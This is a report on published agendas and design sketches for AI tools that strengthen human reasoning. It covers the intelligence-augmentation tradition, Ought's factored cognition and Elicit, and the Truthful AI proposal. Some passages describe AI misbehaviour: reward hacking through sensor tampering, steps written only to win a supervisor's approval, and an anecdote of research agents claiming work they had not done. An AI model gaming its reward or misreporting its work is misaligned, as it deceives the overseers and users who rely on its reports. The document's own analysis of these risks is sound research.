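# Published project agendas and design sketches for AI that strengthens human reasoning

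## What these agendas are and what they assume

Since about 2018, a loose group of researchers, institutes and funders has published agendas, which are lists or programmes of AI tools they would like built. Most of them worry about what advanced AI will do to the world, and the tools would help people cope with it by helping them judge whether claims are true, foresee events, make decisions and reach agreements. The proposals range from a browser widget that shows how often a pundit has been wrong to a software negotiator that rival governments could trust with their secrets.

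Most of these agendas propose projects for other people to build. Lukas Finnveden's *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (2024) introduces a series of lists of projects that might be worth someone's time, without specifying whose. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers nineteen tools, far more than Forethought could build itself, since it is a research group that started in mid-2024 and expected to stay quite small. In *AI tools for collective epistemics*, Forethought wrote that it hoped to inspire other people to get started. But Ought, a nonprofit research lab, built a research assistant called Elicit, and the AI Objectives Institute and the Collective Intelligence Project both ran projects of their own. Funders also publish agendas, as calls describing what they would pay for.

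### One entry, in brief

Forethought calls its entries design sketches. Each one briefly describes a tool that does not yet fully exist, covering what the user sees, how the tool might work inside, whether it is feasible, and where to start. "Reliability tracking", from Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), is a typical example.

The user sees a browser widget that rates public figures on their past statements and attaches a warning to the unreliable ones. Anyone who doubts a rating can look at the individual evaluations and adjust the method. To produce a rating, the software first compiles a database of the person's public statements. It then samples specific claims, dates them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model scores factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened next, and promises by whether the person kept them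 in reasonable time. Finally, the software combines the scores into a rating for each type of claim, so a reader might learn that an executive is reliable on one topic and overpromises on another.

Forethought roughly estimates that checking one person's track record might cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It assumes that checking a claim might take thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill) and that a record might contain anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. The low end of the cost range looks optimistic. Forethought prices 1,000 tokens from a high-quality model at one to ten cents in the same piece, so checking 300 claims at 2,000 tokens each would cost between $6 and $60. A few cents would cover only a record with very few claims, or a check by a much cheaper model.

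For a first product, the sketch suggests ratings of technology pundits for people who spend much of their time online, or assessments of company statements for sale to firms that trade on them. Forethought considers the technical side more or less feasible already. It expects more difficulty with the social problems: getting people to use the widget, earning trust when those with bad scores have strong reasons to attack it, and avoiding lawsuits against its maker.

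Few entries in the other agendas are this detailed. Many are a bullet point, or a table row with a sentence or two on why the tool might help.

### Who published what

Finnveden's January 2024 series included a list of project ideas on how people reach correct beliefs, now on Forethought's website as *Project ideas* (2024). That August he published a more selective essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt then made a general case for building protective tools early, and the design sketches came after that.

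Through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the Future of Life Foundation, which helps new organisations get started, offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend twelve weeks on pilot projects. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, written by members of the foundation's staff in a personal capacity, describes a shared infrastructure for tracing and assessing claims. Ben Goldhaber published the same text on his own site as *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, set out what it wanted to support.

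| Agenda | Authors | Date | Form | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues | from 2018 | research programme, later a product | AI safety researchers and funders |
| AI Objectives Institute | Peter Eckersley and colleagues | from 2021 | research programme | researchers, builders and institutions |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | from 2022 | white paper, then pilot projects | governments, AI companies and funders |
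| Finnveden, project list | Lukas Finnveden | January 2024 | annotated list, tagged by the skills each project needs | people looking for a project |
| Finnveden, essay | Lukas Finnveden | August 2024 | essay with a shortlist of projects | people choosing among technical projects |
| Forethought, case for early tools | Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt | March 2025 | argument with tables of applications | people who work on existential risk |
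| Future of Life Foundation, fellowship | the foundation | 2025 | call for applicants | researchers and builders |
| Forethought, design sketches | Forethought | December 2025 to February 2026 | illustrated sketches | builders, and anyone who needs help picturing the tools |
| *A Full Epistemic Stack* | Ben Goldhaber and others at the Future of Life Foundation | around the start of 2026 | essay, first of a series | toolmakers and sceptics |
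| Coefficient Giving | Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto | closed February 2026 | request for proposals | nonprofits, companies, academics and individuals |

These documents are not independent of one another. Finnveden gave substantial input to Coefficient Giving's call, and the Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the case for early tools (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt 2025, *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*). Forethought thanks Stuhlmüller, Finnveden and Goldhaber for their input to the sketches. So when several agendas agree, the agreement often comes from one circle of people, and it should count for less than agreement among the same number of independent documents.

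### The working vocabulary

Epistemics means how people or societies form, check and share beliefs, and how well they do it. It covers both a reader deciding whether to believe a headline and the newspapers, journals and agencies that publish headlines and findings. Finnveden's standard for good epistemics is that the people or machines making important decisions should hold informed, unbiased beliefs that take in as much of the available evidence as is practical. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic risks" for the dangers AI poses to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. An epistemic tool is software that helps its users find out what is true or how reliable a claim or source is. Several agendas list coordination tools alongside epistemic tools. Coordination tools, such as automated negotiators, are meant to help people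 who already know what they want get it without conflict.

Transformative AI is AI that could automate most economically relevant work or change society on a comparable scale. The term is defined by the AI's effects, not by how it works or whether it has a mind. Its arrival matters here mainly as a deadline for the proposed projects. Finnveden, writing in 2024, chose projects that would be especially valuable if such AI arrived within about ten years.

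That deadline explains the interest in differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The order matters even if both technologies eventually exist. For example, the world is in a different position if a method for detecting engineered viruses comes a year before the method for making them rather than a year after. The full idea includes slowing down dangerous technologies, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider only speeding up protective applications of AI.

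A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Scaffolding is the code and prompts around it that break a task into steps and give the model tools. Reliability tracking would need a lot of scaffolding: one prompt to extract claims from a speech, another to classify them, a search tool to fetch the sources, a third prompt to compare each claim with its source, and ordinary code to store and combine the results. Small groups can write scaffolding because it costs far less than training a model, but a later model may be able to do the whole task without it.

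Ground truth is an independent record of the right answer that researchers can score a tool's output against. Forecasting questions eventually have one, because the event either happens or doesn't. Finnveden points out that researchers don't have to wait, since they can take a model whose training data stops at a known date and ask it about later events whose outcomes are already known. This is tricky because a news article updated after the event can leak the answer. Large parts of ethics and philosophy have no ground truth, and Finnveden hopes that reasoning habits that work on checkable questions will carry over to them. Political controversies fall in between. For these, Forethought's best guess is that reliability tracking should either let users name the sources they trust or mark the matter as controversial.

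Even when a question has a right answer, a person may be unable to tell whether an AI has found it. Scalable oversight covers methods for checking AI work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges, on the theory that a flaw is easier to spot once an opponent has pointed it out. In another, amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving those to AI assistants. The field developed around keeping AI systems under control. It overlaps heavily with work on strengthening human reasoning because a minister reading an AI-written briefing on an unfamiliar subject has much the same problem as an engineer supervising a model cleverer than she is.

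A theory of change is the series of steps by which a project is supposed to achieve its goal. For reliability tracking, the steps are roughly as follows. Somebody builds the tool, and its ratings are accurate. Enough readers see the ratings, or enough platforms display them, that a bad rating has consequences for a public figure. Public figures respond by saying fewer false things, and people who rely on public debate then make better decisions. If any step fails, the project doesn't achieve its goal, and accurate ratings complete only the first step.

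### The argument in premises

Most of the agendas from 2024 onwards rest on the same argument, though no single document lays it out in quite this form.

1. *AI will soon pose hard, high-stakes decisions.* Coefficient Giving expects many of them to concern the deployment of AI itself, plausibly under heavy time pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the paper that sets Forethought's general direction, expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers, even if the supply of computing power stops growing. This is an empirical premise, a forecast that time will settle.

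2. *Many disasters would come from avoidable mistakes.* Very few powerful people want AI to seize control or humanity to die out, so if either happens, it will probably be because someone misjudged the danger. Finnveden calls these "unforced errors" and says that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. The Future of Life Foundation adds failures to coordinate, which are a little different, since two rivals can both see the danger clearly and race anyway. The premise is empirical but hard to test, because it concerns what better-informed people would have done.

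3. *AI tools could reduce those mistakes.* Two empirical claims sit inside this one: that the tools can give good answers, and that the people making the decisions will listen to good answers and ignore bad ones. Of everything in the argument, this is the easiest to study now. Researchers can score a tool against ground truth, or give it to half of a group and compare the decisions of the two halves.

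4. *The tools will not arrive early enough unaided.* Finnveden puts this cautiously: it is unclear whether AI's ability to analyse the new problems will come before or after the abilities that cause them. Coefficient Giving expects companies to get rid of invented court cases and other glaring errors, since those cost them customers, but to leave subtler biases in place. Mild flattery may even help sales. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that markets will supply most valuable tools not long after they become possible, and think a gap of months could still matter. This is an empirical premise about markets and timing.

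5. *Outsiders can speed them up.* They can collect data, write benchmarks and scaffolding, design interfaces, or prepare institutions to adopt a tool quickly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that commercial investment may swamp such efforts and that new models may make them obsolete. The premise is empirical and causal, so testing it means estimating when a tool would have appeared had the outsiders done nothing.

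Not every agenda fits this pattern exactly. *A Full Epistemic Stack* puts more emphasis on shared knowledge being a public good that nobody has enough reason to pay for, and on language models having only recently made the infrastructure practical. The three oldest agendas started from related concerns. Ought wanted machine learning to be as useful for open-ended questions as for tasks with a clear score, the AI Objectives Institute feared that AI would amplify the faults of existing institutions, and the Collective Intelligence Project wanted the public to have a say in how AI develops.

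All five premises are empirical, and the argument could fail if any of them is false. It also depends on two value judgements. The first is what counts as a mistake, which is easy to settle for human extinction but much harder for a disputed law or a war that one side wanted. The second is that somebody ought to build these tools, which requires judging that they would do more good than harm, and more good than other uses of the same people and money. Coefficient Giving considered one possible harm, that paying for better reasoning tools might also make AI more capable in general. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive, partly because the sums involved were small.

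## The intelligence-augmentation tradition, from Licklider to language models

Intelligence augmentation means using machines to help people think better, rather than to think for them. The idea is decades older than worries about transformative AI, and most of the tools on the recent lists derive from it. Its founders asked what a person does while thinking, and which parts of that a machine could take over.

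### What a machine could add

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, Ashby (1956) treated problem solving as selecting a right answer from a set of candidates. A child who names an object, for example, selects one word from all the words she knows. Ashby suggested, fairly tentatively, that what people call intellectual power may just be the power to select appropriately.

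Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of options. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits, so someone who has supplied 2 bits and then 3 more still needs another 0.7. The total is fixed, but more than one person can contribute to it. In his example, a husband rules out cars that cost £1,000 or more and leaves the rest of the choice to his wife.

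Selection can be amplified, much as physical power can. A crane driver lifts a locomotive by moving a handle, because coal or oil supplies the energy. Ashby worked out a similar case for a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, each time either up or down, which comes to 36,500 one-bit selections a year. If the owner can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits' worth of design choices, those choices produce 36,500 correct selections over the year, an amplification of about 36. The surroundings supply the missing information, since the thermostat responds to them directly. Ashby concluded that intellectual power could be amplified too, and wondered whether people might deal with the ills of society by building a regulator with much more than human capacity.

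The arithmetic is correct, but the thermostat is a favorable example because its builder knows the right temperature and the same task recurs all year. Nobody can specify a comparable target for a wise treaty.

Ashby also explained when an enormous search becomes manageable. He imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number wouldn't fit across his page. Repeatedly asking which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take just over four minutes at one question a second. This works only if the searcher has a practical way to divide the problem into groups or separate parts. Ought's later work on splitting hard questions into small ones depends on a similar condition.

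In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) describes trying to log what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. Keeping records soon became his main activity, so he cut the logging back. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds.

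This is a sample of one, as Licklider admitted, and he was recording himself. If the figure is accurate, a machine that did all the preparation instantly would leave the remaining 15% of the time unchanged, so he would get through the same work at most six or seven times faster. The benefit could be larger, because he found that whether the clerical work was feasible had largely determined which problems he attempted.

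Licklider drew a division of labour from this. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions, judge the results and handle the rare situations that nobody had programmed for. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and, where the statistics allowed it, make elementary evaluations of possible actions. Some of this has dated, because language models now propose hypotheses and do much of the recall that Licklider left to people, such as remembering that somebody did relevant work in 1947 and roughly which journal it was in.

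Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The AI researcher Karpathy (2023) highlights the same point in *Licklider 1960*, his notes on the paper, that augmentation may be a passing phase before full automation and still last long enough to be worth planning for.

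### Engelbart's larger unit

Douglas Engelbart wanted to change much more than who did the clerical work. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, observed that anyone who functions well in a modern society is already heavily augmented, by four kinds of means:

- **Artefacts** are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
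- **Language** is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols for those concepts.
- **Methodology** covers the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems.
- **Training** brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they are of practical use.

Engelbart wanted to improve the system formed by a trained human being together with artefacts, language and methodology. He credited the term "intelligence amplifier" to Ashby and rejected it at first. He then decided it fitted, because he took it to mean that the whole system became more intelligent, not that anyone's native intelligence increased.

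Engelbart wanted to redesign the parts together because people build skills out of other skills. Organising a committee involves writing memos, and writing a memo involves planning and composing. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any line of an old draft into a new one. At first this only saves retyping. But once rearranging text is easy, the writer can write down thoughts in any order and sort them later, and can keep more elaborate working files because updating them takes so little work. Each change makes further changes worthwhile. By the same reasoning, someone who buys the machine but keeps the old habits only saves some retyping.

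Engelbart also tried making a tool worse by fastening a pencil to a brick and writing with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and an untrained arm tired after writing a passage twice. He inferred that a civilisation with nothing better to write with would have kept different records and developed different concepts. This inference is plausible but speculative, since the experiment supports only the claim that a clumsy tool makes writing harder.

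Engelbart recommended starting the research with computer programmers, because their work has an unusually clear test, whether the program runs properly, and because better programming would speed up the laboratory's own research. Groups of four to six people would spend the first phase mainly developing language and methodology, with little change to the equipment. He expected that by the end, getting people to accept the new techniques might be the most critical problem.

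The Doug Engelbart Institute, which is not a neutral source, writes in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* that research and markets took a very different path and fell far short of what Engelbart had laid out. Its page *Historic Firsts* points out that most of his awards were for technology such as the computer mouse, although technology was not the main focus of his research.

### How the idea entered AI safety

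In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought intelligence amplification into the debate about superhuman machines. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought amplifying people was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in developing human intelligence. His proposed projects included human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software to help groups work together, and decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

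Vinge had hoped this route would be clearly safer, but he admitted that it was not. Amplifying individuals could create what one of his reviewers called a rather sinister elite. People carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and a mind designed from scratch might be more benign. In politics, he added, software for running meetings would enforce the power of whoever wrote its rules. These worries concern who holds the tools, so making the tools more accurate would not address them.

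By 2017 machine learning had made a different kind of tool possible. Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, contrast outsourcing a task to a machine with giving people new operations to think with. Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. They used a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which can describe a letter with 40 numbers in place of the 4,096 pixels of its image. To make a font bolder, the tool averages those numbers over some bold fonts, subtracts the average for some non-bold ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the font at hand:

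new font = old font + *a* × (average of bold fonts − average of non-bold fonts)

Raising *a* makes the result bolder. The network learned from professional fonts that the hole in a capital A should stay open, so the tool moves the crossbar down, whereas a crude program would thicken every stroke and fill in the hole. Someone who plays with the tool for a while can start to think of boldness or serifs as things to turn up and down, even away from the computer. Carter and Nielsen call this changing "the substrate of thought itself". The essay *Cognitive Artifacts* quotes this passage and gives the abacus and Arabic numerals as older examples of tools that people can internalise.

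Users can internalise a tool's mistakes as well. Carter and Nielsen describe face models in which adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because women in the training pictures were smiling more often than men. A designer who learned to think with such a tool might never notice the mistake.

The distinction helps sort later proposals. A widget that rates pundits gives its readers an answer. It would also be a tool for thought in Carter and Nielsen's sense if, after a few months of using it, readers had become better at spotting unreliable pundits on their own.

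In 2023 Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called janus published the post "Cyborgism", which applied intelligence augmentation to AI safety research. They opposed training AI systems to act as autonomous research assistants, and proposed instead that people work closely with language models in ways that add to human agency without handing it over to the AI. They aimed to speed up AI safety research more than AI research in general. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to cyborgism, participants in two training programmes, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, took up the approach that year. Kees wrote in a comment that the whole point was to keep the human fully in control, and agreed that this requires a way to tell whether the human still has control.

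Licklider's figures suggest a difficulty for this plan. As the machine's part of the work gets faster, the human's part takes up more of the total time, so a rival gains more by removing the human.

### What the tool agendas kept and dropped

The recent agendas kept Licklider's division of labour, at least as an ideal, in which people choose the goals and make the final judgement while software searches and compares. They also kept much of Engelbart's imagined office. In a fictional demonstration in his report, a computer called the Clerk examines the structure of an argument, looks for inconsistency or redundancy when someone adds a statement, and points out weaknesses. Sixty years later, *A Full Epistemic Stack* proposed something similar for public knowledge. Forethought expects social problems to be harder than technical ones, which echoes Engelbart's worry about acceptance.

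Later agendas mostly leave out training and methodology. Forethought's design sketches, for example, have no standard section on what the user has to learn or how an office should reorganise its work. Forethought's real-time decision aids come closer to Engelbart, since they would help people as they make decisions.

There are decent reasons for leaving training out. People can talk to a language model in ordinary English, while the researchers in Engelbart's story had designed a special language for their computer. Tools that require a course attract fewer users, and Finnveden was planning for transformative AI within about ten years. But if Engelbart was right about how skills build on one another, people who adopt a good tool without changing their habits will miss most of the gain.

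### Whether a person with a machine does better

The tradition's main premise is that a human and a machine together outperform either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this in a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

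The average combines two opposite results: combining people with AI helped by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but adding a person hurt by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People who are worse than the AI at a task are apparently also bad at knowing when to overrule it. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising than decisions, but only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from such tasks.

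People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. This is the more relevant comparison for most of the tool agendas. If a minister is going to make the decision anyway, the tool is useful if she decides better with it than without it. The comparison with AI alone matters once somebody could reasonably hand the whole task to the AI.

Most of those experiments predate capable chatbots, and later studies show that a stronger model doesn't automatically help its user. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left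 out important details, and some failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. These are failures of method, the part of Engelbart's system that the agendas dropped.

Experts can also misjudge their tools, so a tool's popularity with its users is poor evidence that it helps them. Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but by then many developers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI, which skewed the comparison.

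The models in the medical study and the original METR trial were far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models should widen the gap between people with AI and people without it, at least for those who know how to use them, but should also increase the number of tasks on which the human partner makes the result worse. Chess has already gone through this. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a public match in which both sides could consult a computer, much as Vinge had proposed, and for some years human-computer teams could beat the best programs. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

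## Ought's reasoning assistant and the Truthful AI proposal

Ashby's shortcut through an enormous search works only if somebody can divide the problem into parts. Ought spent its first years trying to find out whether ordinary reasoning can be divided this way, using people as stand-ins for AI systems. Its central idea, factored cognition, is to break a hard question into many small, mostly independent ones, so that a group can answer it even though each person sees very little of the whole.

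### One question, split among strangers

Ought often used literature reviews as an example, including one on whether taking iron supplements would help someone. A person who is tired but not anaemic might ask this.

1. The first helper receives the question and doesn't try to answer it. She asks two smaller ones: which trials gave iron to people who were tired but not anaemic, and what do the reliable trials show?
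2. Each smaller question goes to a different helper, who sees only that question and the documents attached to it. Someone assessing one trial may split the work again and ask whether it used a placebo. A helper further down reads two paragraphs of the paper and answers that the control group took a dummy pill.
3. The answers go back up. Say the helpers found three trials, threw one out because it had no placebo, and reported less tiredness in both of the others. The first helper combines this into an answer: iron will probably help a little.

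Ought suggested giving each helper about fifteen minutes, so that nobody could build up an understanding of the problem that wasn't written down. The isolation makes the reasoning visible but also causes mistakes. If the first helper had forgotten to write "not anaemic", the second would have accepted trials on anaemic patients, and nobody above her would have noticed.

The safety motive came from amplification, in which AI assistants do the helpers' work. If machines learned to imitate the helpers step by step, a harmful answer could only result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Ought didn't consider this a guarantee, since steps that each look reasonable can still lead to a bad result. Some thinking may also be hard to divide among helpers. For example, a student solving an exercise halfway through a maths textbook relies on concepts from all the earlier chapters, which a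 stranger given fifteen minutes wouldn't have.

### What happened with real people

In July 2018, Ought (2018) reported that it had run only informal experiments, in which a single user did the whole breakdown. It did not yet know how much harder the work gets when the helpers really are isolated from each other.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* page includes a January 2020 report on experiments with film reviews. Ought wrote short arguments for claims about a review, some valid and some not, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

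Disagreement matters because errors compound over the steps of an argument. If each participant judges a step correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five judgements on a five-step argument are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Having several people check each step helps with random slips, but not with a step that most people misread without its context.

Ought expected larger trees of questions, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to improve the results, so this is not a refutation of factored cognition. But the list includes no human experiments after that report. Its next entries date from September 2022 and concern programs that split work among calls to a language model.

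### Process and outcome

Ought set out a broader argument in *The spectrum* (2022). Developers can train a system on outcomes, by rewarding whatever produces good results, or on process, by checking that each step is sensible. Engineers relied on process with the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they had never seen an identical telescope succeed or fail.

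Ought gave two reasons to prefer process. One is that outcomes often arrive too late to learn from. A company can find out within seconds whether a video held someone's attention, but a government may wait thirty years to see what a policy did. If AI improves mainly where feedback is fast, it will get better at persuasion and product design sooner than at long-range planning. The other is that a system trained to score well may learn to raise its score illegitimately, and a capable enough system could do so by tampering with the sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the scoring.

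The second reason is weaker than it looks, because approval of a step is also a score. A model that learns to win its supervisor's approval may write steps that merely look sensible. This is harder to do when the steps are short and simple, so the argument again depends on whether hard problems can be broken down into such steps.

Ought acknowledged that training a whole system on its final results nearly always improves those results, but gradually destroys the separate meaning of the parts. Image recognition and language processing had both moved to this kind of training. Ought hoped that process-based systems might stay process-based by rejecting changes that made them harder to understand, but admitted that this looked like a much narrower target than outcome-based systems.

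### The test on research papers

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) applied the approach in Elicit, Ought's research assistant. Elicit's existing method ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to a question and had a language model answer from the top one. The researchers ran it on papers where they knew the right answers, used a record of every intermediate step to find where it went wrong, split or rewrote the failing step, and ran the method again. They built a tool called ICE to display those records.

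| Task | Answers tested | Elicit's existing method | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Most of the old errors came from picking the wrong paragraph. To fix this in the last two tasks, the researchers asked the model how probable it found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" after each paragraph. If the sentence has *t* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *pₜ*, the paragraph's score is

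(*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₜ*)^(1/*t*)

A low score means the sentence is unlikely according to the model, so the paragraph probably does contain the answer. The gains came from keeping every paragraph that scored below a threshold and showing the model some answers written by experts. The researchers developed this method for medical trials, and it also worked on the language-processing papers, which is decent evidence that they hadn't just tuned it to one subject.

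The placebo result is less impressive, because a crude program that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" got 94%, or 45 of 48 papers, against 47 for the elaborate method. The crude program did badly at describing the placebo, though, scoring 10%. The elaborate method also included a chain of questions modelled on how the researchers read a trial, going through each group of patients in turn. Almost all of the improvement came from asking the same question of every paragraph and combining the answers, rather than from this chain.

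The researchers always had the correct answers when deciding what to fix, so the experiment couldn't test the questions where Ought's case for supervising process was strongest, those nobody has the answer to, such as the effects of a policy in thirty years. Many of the gains also came from helping a 2022 model handle a long document, which newer models do far better unaided. Reppert and colleagues expected that, without better infrastructure for supervising process, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision" on performance.

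### From nonprofit to company

In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. Most of the staff moved to the new company. Ought (2023) said that an independent board had made the decision, with an outside valuation, and that the new company could raise money on a scale the nonprofit couldn't. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for some years.

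Elicit raised $9 million when it separated from Ought, at which point it had more than 200,000 monthly users. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, with more than 400,000 monthly users. By October 2026 Elicit advertised on its home page that it was trusted by "over 5 million researchers". That figure may count everyone who ever signed up, so it can't be compared with the monthly figures.

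The 2026 version of Elicit searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. It automates much of a systematic review, in which researchers screen all the studies on a question and extract data from the relevant ones. An agent can also plan its own research and write reports. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for new evidence on a cancer therapy every Monday and updates a summary. Academics are the largest group of users, but pharmaceutical companies are increasingly important customers, and use Elicit for tasks ranging from ranking drug targets to defending a price to regulators.

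*Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) reports a test by Elicit's own staff in which Elicit's first 50 results included 60.3% of the relevant biomedical papers, against 40.3% for the next best of four web search services. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects evaluations of AI search tools, Elicit's results contain less irrelevant material than those of completed review searches but miss more of the relevant studies, and they have varied when people repeated a search. The wiki also recommends that a person check the data Elicit extracts. Some of the evaluations it collects probably tested older versions of Elicit.

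### What survived of the safety purpose

Elicit has said it would contribute to AI safety by improving the reasoning behind important decisions and by showing users, companies and AI laboratories that process-based systems work, so that the laboratories would build more of them.

The second part has mostly failed so far. In a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Andreas Stuhlmüller said that the leading models are trained on outcomes. He called Ought's early preference for process "young and naive", though he thought its justification had largely held up. He said he had asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he then asked how many they had really analysed, models replied that they hadn't done it. This is an anecdote from someone who sells the alternative, but a person reading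 only the final report would miss this kind of failure.

Elicit now builds on those same models from other companies. Its agent writes a plan in Elicit's own small programming language, and ordinary software carries it out, so the 9,999th document goes through the same steps as the fifth. This guarantees that each step runs, but not that the model reasons well within it, and Ought had wanted that reasoning to be open to inspection too. Jungwon Byun, the other founder, has also moved away from reading every step in order, which she considers too slow. She prefers independent checks, such as whether a conclusion changes when the inputs do.

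The first part of the purpose has held up better. Elicit still describes its mission as better reasoning for high-stakes decisions, and it took part in a 2025 hackathon on AI tools for epistemics. But a drug company's choice of molecule is quite different from the decisions that worried Ought. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that the choices of governments and large AI projects will probably matter most, and that AI's effect on the quality of reasoning "could go either way". Serving scientists may be a sensible way to reach those decision-makers, and it pays for the work, but Elicit's growth figures don't measure progress toward reaching them.

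### A standard for what AI systems state

Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, two members of the board that sold Elicit, had earlier led *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), a proposal that was not tied to a product. It called for rules about false statements by AI systems, and for institutions to apply them. Ought wanted people to inspect a system's reasoning, but these institutions would judge a statement regardless of how the system arrived at it.

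The paper separates three properties that are easy to run together:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes it.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

An honest system will be truthful only if its beliefs are true. A sales assistant trained both to close sales and to be honest could satisfy both demands by coming to believe that a useless supplement works. Honesty is also hard to check, because inspectors would have to establish what a system believes, or whether it has beliefs at all. To check truthfulness, they can compare the system's statements with the world.

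Nobody can avoid every error, so Evans and colleagues proposed a standard against negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Suppose a medical assistant recommends a drug whose maker withdrew it an hour ago. The statement is negligent if the assistant could have looked up the withdrawal, as comparable systems do, but merely false if no source available to it had the news. The standard therefore becomes stricter as AI improves.

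The proposal is more lenient on disputed questions. Flatly asserting that minimum wages don't reduce employment could count as negligent, because the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. A system could still present this view as its own reading of the evidence and mention that many people disagree. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. The paper acknowledges that developers might respond by adding too many caveats, and expresses hope that irritated users would choose other products.

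A system could also mislead people using only true statements. To address this, the paper suggests that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted auditor would judge the last three minutes of the conversation misleading. If the auditor has a public record of past rulings, a false answer to that question is itself a negligent falsehood. The method works only if users ask such questions and the system answers them.

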